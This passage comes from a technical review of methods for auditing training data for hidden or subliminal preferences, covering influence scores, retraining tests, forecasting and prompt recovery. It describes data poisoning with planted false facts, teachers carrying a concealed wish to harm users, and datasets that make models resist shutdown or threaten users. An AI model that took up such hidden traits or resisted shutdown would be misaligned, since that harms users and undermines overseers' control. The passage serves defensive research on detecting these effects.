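Sindlinger and colleagues summarise the results of applying such methods to large models. Roger Grosse and colleagues, who first applied them at that scale in 2023, found that the most influential passages tended to share the query's surface features more than its meaning. Laura Ruis and colleagues studied models with 7 and 35 billion weights, and found documents supporting the facts in a model's answers among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. Tyler Chang and colleagues found that an influence method called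 TrackStar was worse than BM25, an ordinary keyword search, at finding passages that state a fact. Matthew Kowal and colleagues reported in 2026 that the usual scores pick out examples related to general concepts in the query, and that measuring f by an internal representation of the trait works better. With the usual scores, an auditor of political lean could get a list of passages about taxes, whatever their slant.

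### How well influence scores match retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the influence scores against retrained models. They trained small GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences containing a certain grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, which showed that the removed sentences had made the difference. The influence method should therefore have ranked those sentences highly.

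The share of the ten most influential examples that contained the construction varied widely. It reached 86 percent for sentences like "There are few cars", but was at most 51 percent for negative words like "anymore" and 30 percent for reflexives like "himself", which keyword search found every time. For facts, the share was at most 35 percent. Many of the other examples were still related to the question. "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", and for facts in the Wikipedia model, two thirds of the top examples mentioned just one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. An auditor could use the list as a source of ideas, but should not assume that the listed examples contain the cue. The researchers trained one model per condition, so chance may explain some of the variation.

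Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that two attribution methods recovered a smaller share of the right documents when more documents stated the same fact, a weakness especially relevant to weak cues. They taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, and varied how many documents stated each fact. With one document per fact, EK-FAC recovered 70 percent of the right documents, and another method, TRAK, recovered about 90 percent. With 50 documents per fact, EK-FAC recovered 45 percent and TRAK under 10 percent. Adding documents that resembled the question but contained no answer reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero.

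The evidence in each document sat in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole text buried it. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model assigns probability p to a token, then

gradient of usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds,

where the negative log-odds are −log[p/(1 − p)]. A token the model has learned to predict with 99 percent confidence therefore contributes only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient, even if it is the token that states the fact. Switching to log-odds and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. On a separate benchmark, switching the loss improved results in actual retraining by up to 4.9 times. The improvement may not carry over fully to an unstated preference. Counting only the top tokens makes sense when one word gives the answer, but an academic tone or a political slant can be spread over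 a whole paragraph.

Attribution works better when a few examples are responsible. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in training data, such as by changing Italy to Canada, then deleted the ten examples that each method ranked highest for each fact and retrained. Models repeated the false facts less often after deletions guided by attribution than after those guided by simpler baselines.

Luo and colleagues tested broader behaviours, starting with a model's willingness to admit that a question has no answer. They ranked the fine-tuning data of four open-weight models by influence, selected 2.5 percent of it, and retrained the models with those examples deleted or given double weight. The changes in behaviour were weak, inconsistent and sometimes in the wrong direction, and the selected examples had little advantage over examples picked at random. Varying the examples' weight did not produce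 a steady trend either.

They then kept the selected prompts and rewrote the responses. The table shows the results for a second behaviour, refusing harmful requests, in OLMo2-7B. The scores are from HarmBench, a safety test on which higher is better. The unmodified model scored 0.841.

| Change to the selected examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
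| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Given double weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Responses rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Deleting the two groups should have had opposite effects, but the scores were identical. Doubling the weight of examples predicted to weaken refusal raised the score slightly. Rewriting responses had a large effect, and the effect was larger for influential examples than for random ones. This doesn't validate the influence scores, because a rewritten response is new training data. The experiment shows that these prompts are good places to teach a behaviour, but leaves open whether their original responses had taught it.

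The most discouraging evidence comes from Rosser and Lee, whose July 2026 paper *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* examined several habits of OLMo models that an auditor would look for, including a liberal lean, a tendency to present both sides and frequent use of bold text. They tried many attribution methods, filtered out the examples that seemed responsible, and retrained, but most of the habits barely changed.

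If filtering the fine-tuning data fails to remove a preference, the data may still be the cause. The preference could come from earlier training, but the filter could also have removed the wrong examples, or the remaining examples could be enough to teach it. The log-linear account of subliminal learning shows how much the last possibility matters. With 10,000 examples whose scores average 0.05 and have a standard deviation of 1, the total push toward the preference is 500. The top 250 examples supply about 600 of it, and the rest are slightly negative overall, so deleting the top 250 would reverse the push. If the scores averaged 1 instead, deleting the top 250 would remove only about 8 percent of the push. So even with perfect scores, filtering would work worst on a tendency that most of the examples share. An auditor could better test for such a tendency by rewriting every answer in a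 neutral form and retraining.

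## Predicting a preference from the data before training

Retraining shows what a cue does, but only after the developer has completed a training run. A forecast would let the developer change the data before training. An auditor can make one by having a strong model read the dataset, or by observing how the untrained model reacts to it. Most of these methods still require the auditor to name the preference, or at least to choose questions that would reveal it.

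### Asking a strong model to read the data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasters on more than 5,000 questions. Each question names a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). The forecaster estimates the probability that training on the dataset will make the failure more common. To find the answers, the researchers fine-tuned 17 models on datasets from a pool of 32 and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions about each of 16 failures. A failure counted only if the model chose the bad answer significantly more often than before training, and by a larger margin than harmless data would produce.

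Frontier models that read 100 training examples and then gave a probability did little better than guessing. Their AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored below chance.

Splitting the judgement into parts worked better. GPT-5 sampled 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and wrote a short report on anything in them that might corrupt a model. A language model then scored how coherently the data pushed towards each failure, and a formula combined the scores:

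log-odds of the failure = w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b.

Here α is how often the failure emerged in earlier training runs, γ is the dataset's score for this failure, B is its highest score for any failure, and b is how often the untrained model already picks the bad answer. Chen and colleagues fitted the weights w to runs on weaker models. The formula had an AUC of 0.80 on five stronger models and datasets not used in the fitting.

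That is well above chance, but the forecasts are rough. Failures emerged in about 22 percent of the test cases, so always predicting 22 percent would give a mean squared error of 0.17, compared with 0.134 for the formula. The formula also relies almost entirely on B, which is the same for every failure, so it is better at identifying data that is generally corrupting than at predicting which failure will follow. The researchers had deliberately put bad answers in most of the datasets, so the result may not hold for data like the tax answers, where a reader would find nothing corrupt.

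Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict how training a model towards one of their 24 traits would change the other 23. They gave Claude descriptions of the traits and the experiment, but no results. Its best forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the changes that fine-tuning produced. The models were again no better at predicting their own changes, getting the direction right 60 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for Claude. In both studies, the researchers had to tell the forecaster which trait to consider.

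### Showing the untrained model a few examples

Graham and colleagues recommend previewing the effects of fine-tuning by putting five training examples in a prompt, which takes almost no computation. In their experiments, this worked for left-leaning economics but hardly at all for right-leaning economics. They also tried it on two datasets from other research groups. One is used to train a model to claim that it is conscious, which also changes its opinions on related matters. On average, the model expressed those opinions 27.4 percent of the time with examples in the prompt and 31.5 percent after fine-tuning. Telling the model to adopt the persona produced a much higher rate than fine-tuning did, 82.3 percent.

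The other dataset was the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. Examples of it in a prompt did not make the model broadly misaligned, which Graham and colleagues consider the correct result because a prompt can't override safety training. But the preview failed to predict the effect of training in the best-known case, so an auditor who relied on it would have approved the data.

Hunter and colleagues' results also suggest that a model's earlier training can make the effects of fine-tuning harder to predict from prompting. They put eight examples of a trait in the prompt and compared the side effects with those of fine-tuning the same model. The correlation was 0.67 for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, which has had no training as an assistant, and 0.16 for the version trained as an assistant. An auditor with access to the base model might therefore learn more by prompting that model,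 although the experiment did not test whether the side effects in the base model predict how the assistant will change.

The auditor can build the prompt without naming a preference, but must choose which questions to ask afterwards. A wide or automated search over questions would help, but not with the number lists from an owl-loving teacher model. Those lists had no visible effect when Cloud and colleagues put them in a prompt.

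### Adding the data to the model's activations

A preference that does not show up in the answers may still be measurable in the activations. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and others, starts with a named trait and computes a direction for it:

v = average activations on answers that show the trait − average activations on answers that don't.

To screen a dataset, the auditor runs its answers through the untrained model, along with the answers the model itself would have given to the same prompts, and calculates

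shift = average of (activations on the training answer − activations on the model's own answer) · v ÷ |v|.

A positive shift predicts that training will strengthen the trait. The subtraction is needed because a prompt about flattery may move the activations along the flattery direction regardless of the answer. The method works only for traits that the auditor can name and illustrate.

The direction may not depend much on which version of the model the auditor uses to compute it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors for four traits, extracted from early published versions of the open model OLMo 3, still steered the behaviour of the finished 7-billion-weight assistant. This supports using one direction to screen data at several stages of training, although steering a model differs from forecasting what a dataset will teach it.

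Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, do without a vector for the trait and use the average of the data itself. They run every training example through the untrained model, record the activations at the last token, and average them at each layer to get h. They then ask the model test questions while adding h to its activations:

new activations = original activations + αh.

The number α sets how much of the data's average is added. If the data contains a faint preference for pandas, adding enough of that average should make the model more likely to name the panda as its favourite animal. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite. Filters had removed anything related to that favourite from the training data.

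| Favourite | Before training (%) | Forecast (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

Three of the four forecasts got the direction right, but the Reagan forecast was far off in size. The New York forecast failed because fine-tuning itself nearly eliminated the model's preference for the city. Training on ordinary data reduced that preference to 0.8 percent, so the slanted data may have raised it slightly, but the method did not predict the much larger drop from fine-tuning in general.

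These figures also make the method look better than it would be in an audit, because Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. An auditor would not know which strength to trust. In a test with the average of four Reagan examples, the rate rose from 9.4 percent to 15.6 percent at strength 1 and 17.6 percent at strength 2, then fell to zero at strength 3, where the model started to produce nonsense. The forecasts for unsafe answers were worse. The method predicted higher rates for two ordinary instruction datasets (47 and 52 percent) than for two code datasets (both 45 percent), but after training the code datasets had higher rates overall.

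The method took about 450 seconds on one GPU, while fine-tuning took roughly 1,700 to 2,500, a useful but not enormous saving. Every example in the slanted datasets came from a process designed to carry the preference, and Wang and colleagues did not test mixtures with ordinary data. As with examples in a prompt, an auditor can compute h without knowing the preference but still has to ask a question that would reveal it.

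### Recovering the prompt behind a dataset

If a teacher with a hidden system prompt wrote the data, an auditor can try to reconstruct the prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduces a method for this called SALVE. Let s* be the hidden prompt. The auditor puts a candidate prompt s in front of the untrained model and measures how badly it predicts the teacher's responses r to the user prompts p:

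loss(s) = −average of log Pr[r | p, s] = constant + average divergence between the model's outputs under s* and under s.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, and it is lowest when s has the same effect as s*. With enough data, then, no prompt can predict the responses better than the one that produced them. (Reducing this loss is the same as raising the data's total log-linear score.) The difficulty is searching through all possible prompts, which SALVE does in three steps:

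1. Replace the system prompt with 128 adjustable lists of numbers, and train only those lists to predict the data. The model's weights stay fixed.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, so that it puts the trained numbers into words.
3. Build up the wording a sentence at a time. In each round, sample 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best prompts so far, test each on 256 training examples, and keep the four with the lowest loss.

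The researchers ran SALVE five times on number lists from each of four teachers, whose favorite animals were cats, dogs, eagles and owls. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. One prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats", though the data contained only numbers. The recovered prompts closed about three quarters of the gap in loss between no prompt and the true prompt. An earlier method that also asks the model to put trained numbers into words succeeded in 17 runs. Seven other ways of searching for a prompt never named the animal. In one of them, GPT-5.4 mini proposed prompts after looking at the data, but it produced only generic instructions about continuing number sequences.

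SALVE is the first of these methods that doesn't require the auditor to name a preference beforehand, since the auditor reads it off the recovered prompt. But SALVE detects the teacher's preference, which may differ from what the student will learn. It recovered the teacher's preferred animal from data that hardly affected two Llama students. Those students picked up the preference when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to their system prompts, or trained only the part of the model that converts tokens into numbers. A recovered prompt is therefore better evidence that the data could pass on a preference under some training settings than that it will do so under the developer's own.

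The method also works on preference data that another model selected. The researchers used a small OLMo model to pick 25,000 of 740,000 pairs in favour of either sycophancy or malice, and ran SALVE with five models on each selection. For almost every model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that let a language model guess the trait, while random pairs almost always gave generic prompts. The recovered prompts can contain invented details, such as a sycophancy prompt that included "I will only compliment you" but also described the assistant as judgmental about carbs.

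SALVE also recovered traits when the data was mixed with unrelated data, but the researchers tested it mainly on datasets made with a hidden prompt. The tax answers were made this way. A dataset written by many people has no hidden prompt, and one short prompt could capture only the dataset's most prominent effects.

### Comparing several datasets from one teacher

In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for what a teacher's datasets have in common. They fine-tune the same base model separately on each dataset and record the change in its weights. A teacher's preference for owls should change the weights in much the same way each time, whereas learning to write code should change them differently from learning to summarise news.

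Simply averaging the changes would not isolate the trait, because the skills usually have larger effects. Egan and colleagues therefore favour directions in which the changes are consistent. With Δ̄ as the average change and S as the matrix of variances and covariances across datasets, their estimate is

trait direction ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄.

If the trait and the skills vary independently, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose the trait moves the weights by 1 on average with a variance of 0.01, and a skill moves them by 5 with a variance of 5. The average change points mostly towards the skill, but after the division the trait's component is 100 and the skill's is 1.

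The researchers tested this on ten tasks, including lists of numbers, lists of minerals and news summaries. Qwen2.5-7B generated all the data while prompted to love a particular animal. To find out what a direction meant, the researchers moved a model's weights a long way along it and read the model's answers. The model began to mention the animal in response to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. By then its performance on the original task had collapsed, but the animal's name was still readable in its answers.

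The auditor doesn't have to name the trait in advance or design questions to reveal it, but does have to fine-tune a model on every dataset, so this is a forecast only in the sense that it comes before the main training run. The calculation returns a direction even if there is no trait, and a harmless habit of the teacher's, such as giving short answers, could be just as consistent as a preference for owls. Egan and colleagues tested only one model, with animal preferences and the same system prompt for every task.

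### The largest test

Ye and colleagues, from the research group Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, built the largest collection for testing forecasts. Each of its 6,575 datasets has about 150 questions and answers, and each produces at least one of eight behaviours:

- recommending self-harm
- encouraging drunk driving
- threatening the user
- resisting shutdown
- speaking as if from the nineteenth century
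- acting distressed under criticism
- recommending academic careers
- siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity

They scored every dataset in three ways. For elicitation, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on the dataset and asked it 75 to 96 questions, most of which did not mention the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour. The average had to exceed the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the untrained model, and at least three answers had to score above zero.

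To measure naturalness, a GPT-5.6 model compared two datasets at a time and judged which looked more like real training data. Single verdicts were unreliable. Swapping the order of the datasets changed the winner in 42 percent of the pairs that had a clear winner in both orders. Ye and colleagues combined 16 comparisons per dataset into a rating like those used in chess, which was much more stable.

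They measured surprise by how badly language models predicted the effect. In one version, three GPT-5.6 models chose from the eight behaviours, and the score was the share that chose wrongly. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 listed four possible effects without seeing the eight, and the score was one minus the quality of the best match. All three GPT models missed the behaviour for 20 percent of the datasets. Auditors usually have no list to choose from, and without one Claude fully identified the effect for only 19 percent of the datasets.

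One of the datasets that all three got wrong consists of cheerful advice about dinner and homework, such as what to do with a rotisserie chicken. When asked to plan a Saturday night for visiting friends, the model trained on it suggested setting up a bar in the back seat of the car. No example mentions alcohol or driving, though in hindsight the breezy, reassuring tone may be the cue.

### Why the researchers' score is 63 percent or 21

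Ye and colleagues then gave 64 of the datasets to machine learning researchers, most of them doctoral students. The 21 who passed an attention check made 168 guesses about which of the eight behaviours a dataset would produce. For each guess, they saw ten examples from the dataset and could open the rest. The table compares their guesses with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made three per dataset. The table's last row gives the score for choosing the same answer every time, calculated from the published counts.

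| Forecaster | Correct if the dataset produced the behaviour (%) | Correct only if it was the intended behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 12.5 |
| Machine learning researchers | 63 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86 | 57 |
| Always "resisting shutdown" | 67 | 12.5 |

The study originally counted a prediction as correct only if it named the intended behaviour, the one the search had selected the dataset to produce. Ye and colleagues later found that most datasets also produced other behaviours. They fine-tuned two new models on each of the 64 datasets and accepted any behaviour that appeared in both. The average dataset produced about four of the eight behaviours, so a random guess is right about half the time under this looser scoring.

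Resisting shutdown was the most common behaviour, appearing with 43 of the 64 datasets. Ye and colleagues suspect that almost any kind of fine-tuning makes the small model engage with questions about being shut down instead of giving its usual stock disclaimer. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted shutdown resistance in 64 of the 82 cases where it missed the intended behaviour. Of those predictions, 44 counted as correct, which accounts for 23 percentage points of its 86 percent score.

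A forecaster who never looked at the data could thus beat the researchers by always answering "resisting shutdown". The stricter scoring is better evidence of skill. Under it, the model still had a large lead, while the researchers did only slightly better than chance. A later check on 540 datasets from an expanded collection of 18 behaviours supports relying on the stricter scoring. When language models missed the intended behaviour, they named another real effect 28 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for random wrong answers. Without the two most common behaviours, their rate fell to 9 percent, no better than random.

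GPT-5.6 Sol's 57 percent score doesn't necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that frontier models forecast poorly, because the tasks differ. GPT-5.6 Sol was told that each dataset had one of eight effects and only had to choose which, whereas Chen's forecasters had to judge whether there would be any effect. An auditor has to judge whether there will be an effect and also identify it. But Ye's search favoured datasets that fooled automated judges, so the effects of ordinary data may be easier to predict.

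### Trying the data on a small model first

Fine-tuning other models on the same examples gave the best forecast in Hunter and colleagues' comparison. The changes in those models correlated at 0.71 with the changes in the target, although the three models ranged from 9 to 120 billion weights. An auditor could therefore fine-tune a small model and test it before the developer trains a large one.

Ye and colleagues' collection gives some idea of how far to trust such a trial. They selected every dataset for its effect on Qwen3-1.7B, then fine-tuned five other models on it, from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen3-14B. The behaviour increased in all five models for 72 percent of the datasets, and in Qwen3-14B for 82 percent. It increased in all five for 84 percent of the datasets where the GPT-5.6 models had guessed the behaviour, but for 53 percent where none of the three had. A trial on a small model is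 therefore less reliable for datasets whose effects are also hard to predict from reading the examples.

These figures measure how often an effect in a small model also appears in larger ones. Because every dataset in the collection had already affected the small model, they don't measure how often a large model picks up something that a small one does not, which is what an auditor would want to know after a clean trial. Some of the transfer may also come from fine-tuning in general. Ye and colleagues found that ordinary training data was enough to push some behaviours over their threshold, and for the expanded collection they required each dataset to exceed the results of 40 models trained on random ordinary examples.

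The researchers list other limits too. Their datasets are synthetic and much smaller than commercial ones, they tested only single replies, and many of the effects are weak. Some effects are also not reproducible. When the researchers fine-tuned the same small model again on the 540 datasets, the intended behaviour passed the stricter threshold in only 66 percent of cases. An auditor who uses a small model as a trial should train it several times, and train several more copies on ordinary data for comparison.

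## Whether the audits work on full language model training sets

TURF searched fewer than a million fine-tuning examples, and most of the other audits used far smaller datasets. A pretraining corpus, the text a model learns from before any fine-tuning, can contain hundreds of millions of documents. More data makes a weak cue easier to detect. The difficulties are listing the features to test, paying for the computation, getting the data and knowing whether the answer is right.

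### How many examples a search needs

Suppose a feature of the training examples has a correlation of 0.02 with the auditor's label, which might be the source of each example. If the auditor rescales both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and multiplies them, the products average 0.02 and have a standard deviation of about 1. The cue is then worth 0.02 standard deviations per example, and over n examples

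z ≈ 0.02 × √n.

In 25,000 examples, z is about 3.2. An auditor who had chosen this cue to test beforehand would need a z of only 1.96 and would detect the cue almost nine times in ten.

An auditor who had not named it has to test a list. TURF's 25,000 clusters of prompt attributes make a realistic one. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent now takes a z of about 4.75 on each test, which this cue would reach only about 6 percent of the time. The number of examples that gives an even chance of detection is

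n = (z needed ÷ 0.02)².

| Search | Number of tests | z needed | Examples for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named cue | 1 | 1.96 | 9,600 |
| Every feature on the list | 25,000 | 4.75 | 56,000 |
| Every pair of features | 312 million | 6.39 | 102,000 |
| Every triple | 2.6 trillion | 7.66 | 147,000 |

Testing pairs of features instead of single features multiplies the number of tests by 12,500 but less than doubles the number of examples needed, because that number grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of tests.

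However, few pairs can have a correlation as high as 0.02, because most pairs are rare. If a share q of the examples has the feature, and the label averages d standard deviations higher in those examples than in the rest, then

correlation = d × √(q(1 − q)).

Two unrelated features that each appear in 1 percent of examples appear together in one example in 10,000. Even if that pair raises the label by half a standard deviation, its correlation with the label is only 0.005, and a search over all pairs would need 1.6 million examples to detect it, which is more than Tülu 3's whole fine-tuning set. Detection depends on the number of examples that contain the pair, which would be about 160 of the 1.6 million.

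A pretraining corpus has enough examples for rare pairs, but it is so large that even trivial correlations become statistically significant. In 365 million documents, a search over all pairs would flag correlations as small as 0.0003, and a great many harmless features must have correlations that large. The auditor would have to rank features by effect size instead of significance. Copied and near-identical documents also make the effective sample smaller than the document count. However large the corpus is, the search would still miss any feature that was not on the auditor's list.

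Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, shows weak evidence adding up in practice. An Olmo 3 assistant, instructed to love either owls or trains, wrote lists of numbers. Amram then used the base model to calculate how much more probable each list was after a description of an owl-loving assistant than after a description of a train-loving one. This score distinguished the owl-loving assistant from the train-loving one with an AUC of 0.62 for a single list and 0.96 when summed over 30 lists. An AUC of 0.62 corresponds to a gap of about 0.43 standard deviations between the two assistants' mean scores, and in simple theory, summing 30 lists multiplies that gap by √30, which gives an AUC of 0.95, close to the observed 0.96.

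GPT-4.1 scored only 0.68 over 30 lists when asked directly which teacher wrote them. The difference was larger for ordinary answers to moral dilemmas, some of which came from an assistant given a "secret desire" to harm the user and told to act helpfully. After filters had removed anything suspicious, the base model distinguished 30 such answers from normal ones with an AUC of 0.94, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.48. The method is promising for large datasets because it only has to run the text through a model once for each description, but the auditor must supply the descriptions. It was also weaker at distinguishing a teacher told to love owls from one with no instructions (0.70), and it couldn't tell a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship from numbers alone.

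### Searching combinations of features

The table makes large searches look easy because it counts only examples. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows that the computation can be far harder. Its example is a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. The classifier rejects every black woman, but an auditor who checks one attribute at a time finds nothing wrong, because it accepts half of each sex and half of each race.

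To catch such cases, the auditor has to check every group that some simple rule can define. Kearns and colleagues measure how badly a classifier treats a group by

violation = group's share of the population × |acceptance rate in the group − overall acceptance rate|.

Suppose a classifier accepts half of all applicants but only 30 percent of a group that makes up a tenth of them. The violation is the group's share of applicants times the gap in acceptance rates, or 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Predicting rejection for everyone in the group and acceptance for everyone else would match the classifier's decisions 54 percent of the time. Conversely, any rule that predicts the decisions better than chance identifies a group that the classifier treats differently, either the people the rule covers or everyone else.

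Finding a mistreated group is therefore equivalent to weak agnostic learning. In that problem, an algorithm must find a rule that beats guessing whenever one of the permitted rules does, even if none of them fits the data well. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always do this quickly, even when the permitted rules are just attributes joined by "and". The same argument applies to training data if the auditor's label replaces the decision and combinations of text features replace the groups.

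This result concerns the worst case. Kearns and colleagues point out that ordinary learning methods often solve such problems in practice, and they used fast regressions to search a crime dataset for groups defined by 18 attributes. An auditor of text can similarly train a classifier on the features and confirm on fresh examples any combination it finds that predicts the label, but a predictive combination may still exist if the classifier finds none. Feldman and colleagues' guarantee clears a dataset when even the best possible classifier predicts the attribute poorly. The auditor can't know that a given classifier is the best possible, so the guarantee mostly can't be applied to text.

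### The cost of attribution

Influence scores don't need the list of features because they compare the gradients of whole examples. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied their TrackStar method to an entire pretraining set of 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens, for a model with 8 billion weights. The computation required grows in proportion to the size of the model and of the dataset, so it doesn't suddenly become impossible at a particular size.

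*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion weights. It compresses and stores each example's gradient, so the gradients don't have to be recomputed for later queries. The smaller of two versions took 334 GiB of disk space and answered 1,000 queries in under four minutes, after one slow pass through the data to build the index. At the same storage per example, TrackStar's 365 million passages would take about 32,000 GiB, which a large AI company could easily store. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran attribution on a larger model, with 110 billion weights, but on only 512 training sequences per run.

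Accuracy is a worse problem than computing time. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) estimated influences for a model with 1.38 billion weights and 18.2 billion tokens of pretraining text in 9.9 hours on a single GPU. The estimates had a correlation of 0.17 with the results of training on different subsets of the data, which was the best of the methods tested. On four fine-tuning datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.40.

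STRIDE also assumes that only a few training examples matter for any one prediction. The paper's illustration for its largest setting has about 50 influential examples among 11.4 million. That assumption may be reasonable for a fact, but it is wrong for a preference that comes from thousands of weak cues. One of the paper's examples also suggests some caution about the rankings. Asked to complete a sentence about humans trying to shut it down, OLMo 2 wrote that it would "not be shut down", and STRIDE traced this to advice for federal contractors on what to do during a government shutdown.

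*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment showing that the choice of what to delete can matter as much as the influence scores. Zachary Coalson and colleagues looked for the sources of toxic language in a small model trained on a billion tokens of web text. Deleting the 10 percent of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Deleting half of the documents reduced it by 33 percent but noticeably damaged the model. The document scores reflected common function words and stray tokens in harmless text as well as real toxicity. When the researchers instead suppressed about 2 percent of the tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Matlin and colleagues note that Coalson's team reused the same selection of tokens from the same text for the larger models, so it is unclear whether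 what they learned would help with another corpus.

### The cost of retraining

Retraining is the better test of cause, but it soon becomes expensive. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix pretraining data, gives the costs of its own runs:

| Model | Training tokens | GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million weights | 1 billion | 0.2 |
| 100 million weights | 3.2 billion | 1.7 |
| 1 billion weights | 32 billion | 233 |
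| 4 billion weights | 80 billion | 1,700 |

Testing one cue with five runs that include it and five that don't would take about 17,000 GPU-hours at the largest of these sizes. Computation grows roughly with weights times tokens, so a single run of a model with 7 billion weights trained on 6 trillion tokens, about the scale of the open model OLMo 3, would need around 220,000 GPU-hours. The same ten-run test would take about 2.2 million GPU-hours, and hardly anyone will run it to explain a slight political lean.

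Very small models can be trained in large numbers. The *LinMix* team trained 1,024 models with 100 million weights each in about 1,800 GPU-hours total. But a model that small may be unable to learn the preference, or may learn it for a different reason than a larger model would. Matlin and colleagues mention a compromise, changing the data only near the end of pretraining. This tests something slightly different, because the same text can have a different effect at another stage. Retraining remains practical for fine-tuning data, and an auditor should prefer it to influence scores.

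### Political content in pretraining text

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit of this kind for political content. It covers six training datasets from three open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia). The researchers sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each dataset, excluding code and mathematics, and had two language models classify every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

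Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from 1.66 in one of OLMo 3's pretraining sets to 6.28 in its fine-tuning data. The true imbalance may be greater, since the classifier often labeled left-leaning news articles as neutral. A sample was enough to estimate the ratio precisely even for OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus, which is 4 terabytes in size. The estimate was 1.77, with a confidence interval from 1.73 to 1.82.

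Sampling works much less well for rare cues. Tülu 3 learned to deny true statements from only about 250 invention questions. If an auditor kept one document in a thousand, the sample would have a 22 percent chance of including at least one of 250 such documents.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances in the documents with the stances of the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The correlation averaged 0.88. This is limited evidence that the text shaped the models, because each correlation rests on just eight points and the pretraining sets also correlated with each other at 0.96. A model's stances would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The researchers say they haven't shown that the text caused the models' stances.

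The audit also measures only what documents openly express. The researchers classed about 95 percent of the pretraining documents as neutral and set them aside. But a model could acquire an unstated preference from those documents, as the effects of dry tax answers on GPT-4.1 suggest.

OLMo 3 already had the same pattern of stances before fine-tuning. If other OLMo models did too, this may be one reason why Rosser and Lee could barely change the models' liberal lean in their retraining experiments by filtering the fine-tuning data.

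### Subliminal learning at different stages of pretraining

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examines how much of its pretraining a student must share with its teacher for subliminal learning to occur, using small models whose histories differ in known ways. Some pairs had the same starting weights but were trained on the data in a different order, while others differed in starting weights, corpus or architecture.

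Number lists passed on animal preferences in every condition, which qualifies the earlier finding that they do so only between closely related models. But the effect was much weaker when the models differed. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of treated students favoured the animal more than every control student did, and among those the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and a different data order, 19 percent did so, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. Some of the strongest transfer between different models also came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. A shared base model is still the main reason to be suspicious of unreadable data.

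Transfer also depended on the stage of pretraining. In Pythia, transfer through number lists stayed weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply, even though teachers made from early versions already had a near-perfect preference. Some versions worked well as teachers but poorly as students. So if an auditor tests a dataset on an early version of a model and sees no effect, they can't assume that the finished model will be safe.

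Tang and colleagues also found a case in which a very simple audit would have worked. The audit compares how often the biased teacher and an unbiased model begin a list with each number. To test how much of the cue was in these counts, they replaced the numbers in the unbiased model's lists with random draws from the teacher's counts. The new lists had no meaningful order, but in Pythia they kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect, so the audit could reveal much of the cue. In OLMo they kept only 5 to 36 percent, so the cue was mostly in the order of the numbers, and the audit could reveal little of it.

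### Data that exists only during training

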